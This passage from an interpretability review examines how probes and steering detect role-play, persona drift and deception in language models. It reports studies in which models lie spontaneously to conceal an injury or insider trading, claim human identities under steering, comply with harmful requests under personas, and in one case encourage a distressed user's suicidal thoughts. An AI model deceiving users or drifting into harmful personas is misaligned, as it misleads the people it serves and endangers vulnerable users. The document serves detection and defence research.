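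The probe in these comparisons learned from labels for situations, not from role instructions. The same study also ran a test closer to the frozen-probe test. It used instructed personas to build directions for 275 roles and seven traits, following the methods of the Assistant Axis and Persona Vectors. The model then read human replies with no role instruction. Technician replies leaned towards the mathematician and statistician directions, Stoic replies towards the devil's advocate, and Doomer replies towards the narcissist and provocateur.

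The impoliteness direction did especially well, separating contemptuous replies from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, although none of the model versions that wrote the replies had been instructed to be rude. This is good evidence that a direction built from instructions can detect conduct that no one asked for. However, the model was only reading finished replies, and contempt is usually visible in the wording, so a text-only classifier might have done just as well. The sycophancy direction was much less useful. When reversed, it separated replies that pushed back from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.57.

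### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from explicit role prompts and then applied it to conversations in which the model had no system prompt. Another model played the user and asked for help with code or writing, talked through emotional problems, or discussed the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject.

The readings stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing but moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models studied, whichever of three other models played the user. None of the conversations included a role prompt, so the axis can't have been detecting one.

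The readings could still depend on other text. Lu and colleagues converted each user message to an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and used it to predict where the next response would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The latest message therefore mattered more than any gradual build-up. An emotional message may lead the model to take on another character, or responses about grief may just lie further along the axis than responses about spreadsheets, whoever is speaking. Comparing in-character and out-of-character responses to the same message would help separate these explanations.

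Some of the messages also came close to assigning a role, so leaving out the system prompt doesn't necessarily remove all instruction. The messages that moved the model furthest included requests to write in a particular voice and demands that it stop performing its usual routine.

Lu and colleagues connected the axis to behaviour, though their main measurement again used role prompts. They gave models one of 275 roles in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Models tended to give harmful answers more often when their first response was farther from the assistant end of the axis. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis can therefore show that a model has left its usual role, but not which role it has adopted.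 For conversations without role prompts, the evidence linking the axis to behaviour comes from case studies, such as one in which Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It also matters whose words the probe is applied to. Beckmann and Butlin compared a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B turns into a character called Aura with a version that kept the model in its assistant role. The axis readings on the user's words were nearly the same in both. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user when processing those words. This was one preliminary experiment on one conversation, but it is a good reason to score only the model's own tokens when looking for drift.

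Fifteen turns may be too few to show that coding conversations are stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked models the same 25 questions at 12 points in real coding sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long. Drift was common, but the average ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points across 23 models, on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The scores are based on what the models wrote, so they could serve as labels for testing the frozen axis on much longer conversations.

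Drift may happen because a model treats its own earlier behaviour as evidence of who it is. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) argues that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context. A model can also drift out of an implied role. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), models with a written persona stayed in character throughout. Without one, the same models first inferred the character from the scenes, then moved away from it as the story grew longer. If a probe detects enactment, its score should fall as the model moves away from the character, even though the scenes that implied the character are still in the context.

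### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Deception research has the clearest figures on transfer from instructed to uninstructed behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for their instruction-trained probes on tests that included a model concealing insider trading without being told to lie. Probes that detected only the word "deceptive" in the prompt could not have achieved this. The default instruction pair did much worse on the wider set of tests that Natarajan and colleagues used, so the degree of transfer depends on the test.

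Luikham ran the comparison in both directions, using labels from a judge for the spontaneous responses and labels from the prompts for the instructed ones. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and has information that reporting an injury will lead to heavy fines. A user then asks whether a faulty guard caused an injury.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
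| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | 0.999 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous responses | 0.918 |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | 0.604 |

The 0.918 result is some of the best evidence that a probe trained on instructions can detect conduct. All the spontaneous prompts contain an incentive to lie, so the probe can't separate the classes by detecting that incentive. The last row shows that activations at the end of the prompt barely predicted whether the model would lie. The instructed probe must therefore have used something in the responses, although it was trained on activations from before any response existed.

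However, Luikham reports the training position and layer that worked best, so the figure is probably a little high. At layers 20 and 25, the same kind of probe classified spontaneous responses exactly at chance. A text-only classifier trained on the instructed responses would also be a useful comparison, since lies may differ from honest answers in wording.

Probes trained on instructed responses transferred poorly to spontaneous ones when they had to identify the type of deception. They recognised 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous responses and tested on instructed ones recognised 94% of honest responses, 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. The instructed prompts name the type of deception, so a probe could have learned to detect the name. Spontaneous fabrications may also be subtler, which is how Hollinsworth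 and colleagues explain why a detector was nearly perfect on prompted lies and close to chance on spontaneous ones.

This failure is a concern for persona probes because they have to tell one role from another, and telling a doctor from a lawyer is more like telling a fabrication from an omission. The task on which transfer succeeded is closer to detecting that a model has stopped being honest or being an assistant.

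Luikham's results also suggest reversing the usual procedure. A researcher could train a persona probe on implied roles, labelled by a judge, and test it on assigned ones. The probe would then have no role instruction to learn from.

### How much a successful transfer rules out

If a frozen doctor probe gives high scores to responses with an implied doctor, it can't be relying only on the words of the assignment or on the presence of a role instruction. But the cues that imply a role are also text. A model that has mentioned a ward and a pager has medical words in its context, and the probe may have learned to detect medical words.

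Training prompts can make this problem worse. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompt for Darwin mentions natural selection, geology and taxonomy, and his biographical facts could easily mention them too. A bare "You are Charles Darwin" would share less vocabulary with those facts. As with reworded assignments, the researcher should also run a text-only baseline on both the context and the responses.

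A probe can also transfer while still depending mostly on the assignment. Take the difference-of-means direction θ = **a** + **e** again, the sum of the shifts from assignment and enactment, and let **c** be the shift that comes from the cues. If the researcher compares responses that enact an implied doctor with ordinary responses to a neutral prompt, their average scores differ by

θ · (**e** + **c**) = ‖**e**‖² + **a** · **e** + θ · **c**

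The last term, the effect of the cues, disappears if both groups of responses follow the same context, for example the same 20 facts, and differ only in whether the model took up the role. The remaining difference is ‖**e**‖² + **a** · **e**. If **a** and **e** are at right angles, the difference is positive whenever enactment has any effect on the activations.

If **a** were three times as long as **e**, assigning the role would raise the probe's score nine times as much as enacting it. The probe could still have an AUROC close to 1 on implied roles if the scores within each group varied little. Successful transfer with the context held fixed is therefore strong evidence that a probe detects something about enactment, but no evidence that enactment is most of what it detects. To test whether it is, the researcher would also need the probe's scores on responses where the model is assigned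 the role but does not enact it.

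## Interventions on activations

The tests so far only read a model's activations, so they can show whether a doctor probe's score follows the role prompt, the answer or both, but not whether the model uses what the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, which helps to trace how a role prompt affects the answer. Steering adds a direction to the activations, such as the doctor vector minus the lawyer vector, to test whether the model then behaves more like a doctor.

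### Removing a persona from one activation

Xu studied prompts of the form "As X, do Y" by running four versions of each one. B stands for a neutral baseline.

| Prompt | Persona | Task |
|---|---|---|
| BB | A thoughtful person | Advise someone facing a difficult decision |
| XB | A primary-care physician | Advise someone facing a difficult decision |
| BY | A thoughtful person | Review a software design |
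| XY | A primary-care physician | Review a software design |

At a given layer and position, the effects of the persona, the task and the two together are

Δ(X) = *h*(XB) − *h*(BB)

Δ(Y) = *h*(BY) − *h*(BB)

Δ(XY) = *h*(XY) − *h*(BB)

interaction = Δ(XY) − Δ(X) − Δ(Y)

The interaction is zero if the persona changes the activation in exactly the same way whatever the task. To test how closely this holds, Xu replaced *h*(XY) with *h*(BB) + Δ(X) + Δ(Y) and used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with its normal ones. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, with eight detailed personas that included a physician and a corporate litigator, the median at layer 14 was 0.229 at the last prompt token and 0.056 at each of the first two answer tokens. Replacing the persona text with "a thoughtful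 person" gave a much larger median, 3.05, on half of the same prompts. The effects of persona and task are therefore roughly additive around the start of an answer.

Xu also checked what the model went on to write. For each persona, Xu listed marker words suggested by its description, such as "symptoms", "differential" and "ruling out" for the physician. The model then wrote 80 tokens in response to each of three non-medical review tasks, giving 24 outputs per condition. Xu applied both interventions at the last prompt token in layer 14.

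| Condition | Outputs with a persona marker | Different markers per output |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no intervention | 66.7% | 1.21 |
| Persona prompt, activation replaced by the sum | 58.3% | 0.92 |
| Persona prompt, Δ(X) subtracted | 62.5% | 0.96 |
| No persona text | 4.2% | 0.08 |

Subtracting the persona's effect from that activation changed the result by one output, while deleting the persona text removed almost all the markers. The persona must therefore affect the answer through something other than that activation.

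Xu takes the 58.3% as a sign that the substituted sum preserves the persona's content. However, the persona text was still in the prompt, and subtracting the persona's effect left slightly more outputs with a marker. This test therefore couldn't have detected a substitution that lost the persona. The markers also measure wording rather than conduct. Some, including "symptoms", appear in the persona's description, so a model could produce them by repeating its prompt.

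Xu then tried the reverse, inserting the persona into a run whose prompt described only a thoughtful person. If one activation contained everything the model needed, the output should have matched the persona prompt's output. Inserting the actual activation from the persona run reduced the median KL divergence from 3.05 to 2.64, which closes about 13% of the gap. Inserting the cached sum reduced it to 2.84, or about 7%. Inserting the cached sum at three to nine layers at once gave values between 2.81 and 3.04. Xu suggests that holding many layers fixed works less well because it stops the model from passing persona content forward in the usual way.

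The most likely explanation is that later tokens keep attending to the instruction, though Xu did not measure this directly. They may also get information about the persona from the task's tokens, which contain some because the task comes after the persona in the prompt. In either case, information about the assignment can enter the response again at each token, even if the probe reads only response tokens.

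To test whether a persona probe relies on the prompt or on the answer so far, one could let a model begin its answer as a doctor, then replace the stored keys and values for the prompt with those from a prompt without the role. If the probe's score fell immediately while the model kept answering like a doctor, the probe would mostly have been detecting information from the prompt. If the score stayed high, the probe would be relying on the answer so far.

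### From the persona's name to the answer

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Poonia and Jain, gives a more detailed account of how a persona's name can affect an answer. The personas are students with different attributes, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and only one token differs between them. Poonia and Jain had Llama 3.2 1B answer multiple-choice questions and selected those that it got right as one student and wrong as another. They then reran the model as the student who got the answer wrong, replaced the output of one component with its output from the correct run, and measured

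effect = change in the correct option's score − average change over all four options

The scores are the model's raw scores for each answer letter, before it converts them into probabilities. The components with consistently large effects were the part of layers 1 to 3 that processes each token separately and the attention in layers 9 to 11. In the first layer, patching only the persona token worked nearly as well as patching every position. The early components had no direct effect on the output, so they must have acted through later layers.

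Poonia and Jain also found attention heads that attended to tokens for racial identities. When they patched in early activations from a persona such as "good student", these heads attended much less to that position. They conclude that the early layers turn the persona token into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses to influence the answer. This fits Xu's results and means a probe in the middle layers could be detecting an enriched version of the word "doctor" that attention has just brought forward from the prompt.

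This is evidence about how one word affects a choice of letter, not about playing a role. The persona also had very little influence overall, since the probability the model gave the correct answer was on average only 0.0027 lower for negatively described students than for positively described ones.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) studies models writing in character and describes three similar stages. The model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and puts that intention into words. On this account, a model often drifts back to a generic assistant style because the persona signal is present but too weak to overcome the default. Strengthening the signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations.

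If this account is right, a probe could still detect a role that the model has stopped playing. Probes at different layers might also disagree, because one detects the clues the model has gathered and another detects the character it is about to express.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

In its simplest form, steering replaces each activation with

*h* + *c* · *v*

where *v* is the direction and *c* sets how strongly to apply it. Lu and colleagues steered along the Assistant Axis, the difference between a model's default responses and its role-played ones. They chose 50 roles that lie close to the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, because models usually take up these roles without giving up their identity as an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions about identity, such as "What is your name?"

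Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to adopt a new identity. Under this steering, Qwen 3 32B said it was born in São Paulo when prompted to be an economist. When prompted to be a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to adopt human identities and Gemma 2 27B nonhuman ones, while Llama 3.3 70B adopted both about equally often. Stronger steering shifted Llama and Gemma to mystical, theatrical prose rather than simply improving how they played the assigned role.

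The role prompt assigned "economist" both with and without steering, but steering moved the enacted role from an AI assistant towards a person with a profession. The axis must therefore affect how fully a model takes up a role, but not which role it takes up, since the profession still came from the prompt. The judge also graded only who the model claimed to be, and a model can invent a childhood in São Paulo without reasoning more like an economist.

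Lu and colleagues also pushed models in the other direction, on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Without intervention, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. The most effective method was activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*v* · *h* − τ, 0)

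Here *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with little effect on four tests of ability. The persona was still in the prompt, but the models were less likely to act on it.

Some evidence also suggests that the axis represents more than the presence of an instruction. Lu and colleagues had base models, which had no training in following instructions, complete "My job is to", a prompt that didn't assign them a role. When the models were steered towards the assistant end, the completions more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

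Steering could also supply examples for testing a persona probe, since it produces different enactments under one role prompt. The researcher shouldn't score the probe during the steered run, however, because the intervention changes the score directly:

θ · (*h* + *c* · *v*) = θ · *h* + *c*(θ · *v*)

A doctor probe's score could rise by the last term even if the answer didn't change. The researcher would instead have to feed the finished answers back to the unsteered model and score its activations.

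### Steering social scale

Qin and colleagues steered along the Granularity Axis, which runs from roles concerned with one person to roles concerned with a whole nation. They asked 40 general policy questions and 12 questions about one person's immediate problem, such as how a renter should respond to a sudden rent increase. A judge scored the scale of each answer from 1 (individual) to 5 (national or larger). The table shows the average scores with the axis added at strengths of −4, 0 and +4.

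| Model and questions | −4 | 0 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, personal | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, personal | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |

The intervention worked most clearly on Llama's answers to personal questions, where the average score rose from 2.00 to 3.17. Nine of the 12 answers scored higher, and scores from a second judge model rose by a similar average of 1.08. Human raters who compared the +4 and −4 answers to these questions chose the +4 answer as the larger in scale 86% of the time.

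The other rows are less convincing. Llama's largest change, the fall from 4.53 to 3.13, came with repetitive or nonsensical text in 42.5% of the answers. Without those answers, the average was 3.00, but only 23 of the 40 answers remained. At larger strengths, Llama often broke down completely. Qwen was already near the top of the scale on general questions, so it had almost no room to rise. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that even a direction that is robust as a representation can be a fragile way of controlling behaviour.

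The scores also don't measure role-play. Adding the axis could change only the topic and vocabulary of an answer. For example, a steered answer about rent may mention regional regulation and national housing strategies but still not be something a housing minister would say.

### Random and shuffled-label controls

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb its output, so researchers need to show that the particular direction they add matters. Qin and colleagues compared the Granularity Axis with random directions and with the Assistant Axis, and neither control reproduced the changes in scale. This is good evidence that a general disturbance didn't cause the effect.

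*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, uses random and shuffled controls to validate its steering effects. A random control replaces the persona vector with an arbitrary direction. A shuffled-label control typically keeps the same responses but shuffles which ones are labelled as showing the persona, then recomputes the difference of means. If the shuffled vector steered as well as the real one, the steering effect would not depend on the labels.

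Their results also show that persona vectors don't depend on one prompt format. For an evil persona in the base model OLMo-3-7B, they built vectors from a character description, from dialogue and from narration, and tested each vector on all three formats. The evil score averaged 1.6 out of 100 without steering, and steering raised it by an average of 12.8 points for description, 9.9 for dialogue and 12.2 for narration. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the fully trained chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

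These vectors can't depend on the words "You are", but the study still combined prompt labels with a judge filter. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the prompt and the behaviour at once. A vector that outperforms this control must reflect a systematic difference between the two classes, but neither this control nor a comparison with random directions can show whether that difference is the assignment, the enactment or both.

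### Why steering leaves both readings open

Successful steering may seem to show that a direction represents the role as played, because adding it makes the model play the role. But a direction that records only the assignment could have the same effect:

1. The model processes "You are a doctor" and computes a signal that it has been told to be a doctor.
2. Later layers use that signal to produce an answer in the role of a doctor.
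3. A researcher adds the signal to a run without a role prompt. The later layers respond as they would to a real instruction, and the answer becomes more like a doctor's.

The same problem applies to the difference-of-means direction θ = **a** + **e**, because adding it adds both the assignment shift **a** and the enactment shift **e**. The model's behaviour might change because of **a**, **e** or their combination, and we couldn't tell which from the output.

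Unlike reading activations alone, steering gives evidence against the possibility that the probe detects a leftover trace of the prompt that has no influence on the answer. However, a signal that a role was assigned can normally influence the answer and still sometimes fail to produce the role. A probe that detected this signal would be wrong in those cases, even though steering with its direction worked well.

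Failed steering is also hard to interpret. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the model may use several directions together. In the study of preferences described next, a probe on Qwen-3.5-122B predicted the model's preferences with a correlation of 0.946, but steering with the probe's direction hardly affected the model's choices.

### A probe trained without role prompts

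*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, is a useful test of this argument because its main probe wasn't trained on role labels. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to complete, and calculated a utility for each task from its choices. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations at the end of the user's message. The model had no persona prompt, so the probe could not have learned to detect one.

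The probe nevertheless predicted the choices of six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character called Damien Kross. Kross's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's. If the probe had detected only what the assistant would like, it should have done about that badly on Kross, but its predictions correlated at +0.243 with his actual preferences, which is weak but clearly in the right direction. An ICML abstract for the study calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas", while the full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the Kross result better.

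Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. This moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99 in the default assistant, and from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average in the six personas. Random directions of the same size had no effect in the default assistant.

Gilg and colleagues considered whether the direction represents compliance with the persona prompt. If it did, strengthening it on either task should make Kross choose the harmful one. Instead, Kross chose the harmless task when they added the direction to that task. This rules out a single compliance signal that makes the model follow its persona more closely, but not a signal attached to each task that marks it as the one to do. They partly acknowledge this when they say that some explanations based on instructions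 or salience remain possible.

Their evidence from conflicting preferences is stronger. In one test, the prompt said that the model hated cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't say how much the dislike should count against such a problem, so that was left to the model. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. A probe that only detected the instruction would have had trouble predicting those changes.

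Other results suggest that the direction represents something closer to compliance. On open-ended questions, adding it made Kross more evil, raising a judge's score from 3.14 to 4.9, but left the default assistant's score at about 1, the lowest possible. The model sometimes refused to play Kross until steering was added. In these cases, the direction seems to strengthen whichever persona the prompt has assigned. But strong steering also made the default assistant turn down some requests as beneath it, so compliance alone can't explain all the results.

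Two tests on fine-tuned models gave conflicting results. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model was tested on 11 fine-tuned characters that had no persona prompt. It predicted the preferences of all 11 better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. In Qwen-3.5-122B, transfer between the default assistant and a fine-tuned sadist was close to zero, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. The tests used different models and different kinds of fine-tuning, so it is unclear which difference caused the near-zero transfer in Qwen.

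The preference probe is much less likely than an ordinary persona probe to be a detector of role assignments, mainly because its training data contained no role prompts and its labels came from the model's choices. Steering showed that the probe's direction could affect those choices. If Gilg and colleagues had trained the probe to separate Kross from the assistant, the same steering result would not have shown whether the probe was detecting role assignments.

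Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the model's choices depend on the direction. When they removed it from every token's activation, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which they tentatively attribute to damage to other directions the model was using. The model can therefore respond strongly to a direction that its normal choices don't depend on. A persona direction that steers well may likewise contribute little to how the model ordinarily enacts a role.

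In another experiment, they presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. Patching all layers reversed the choice in 56.9% of cases. A choice between two tasks can apparently pass largely through one position, whereas Xu found that a persona for a longer answer could not. Patching the end of a role prompt might therefore change a doctor persona's first decision, such as whether to ask a question, without changing the rest of the consultation.

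### Steering with assignment and enactment separately

A better experiment for roles would estimate **a** and **e** separately before steering with either. The researcher could estimate **a** by comparing identical answers after "You are a doctor" and "You are a lawyer", and **e** by comparing doctor-like answers with other answers after the same doctor prompt. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) takes a similar approach to personality traits. It builds directions by comparing high-trait and low-trait responses within matched situations, then tests them on other situations and broader social tasks. A study of roles would also have to use the same role prompt for both groups of responses, or the instruction could still separate them.

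If **a** and **e** both made the model act more like a doctor, the researcher could add **a** in an early layer and hold each activation's position along **e** at its normal value in later layers. If the model then no longer acted more like a doctor, the assignment signal would seem to work through the representation of enactment. If the effect remained, the assignment signal might affect the output separately, or **e** might capture only part of how the model represents acting as a doctor.
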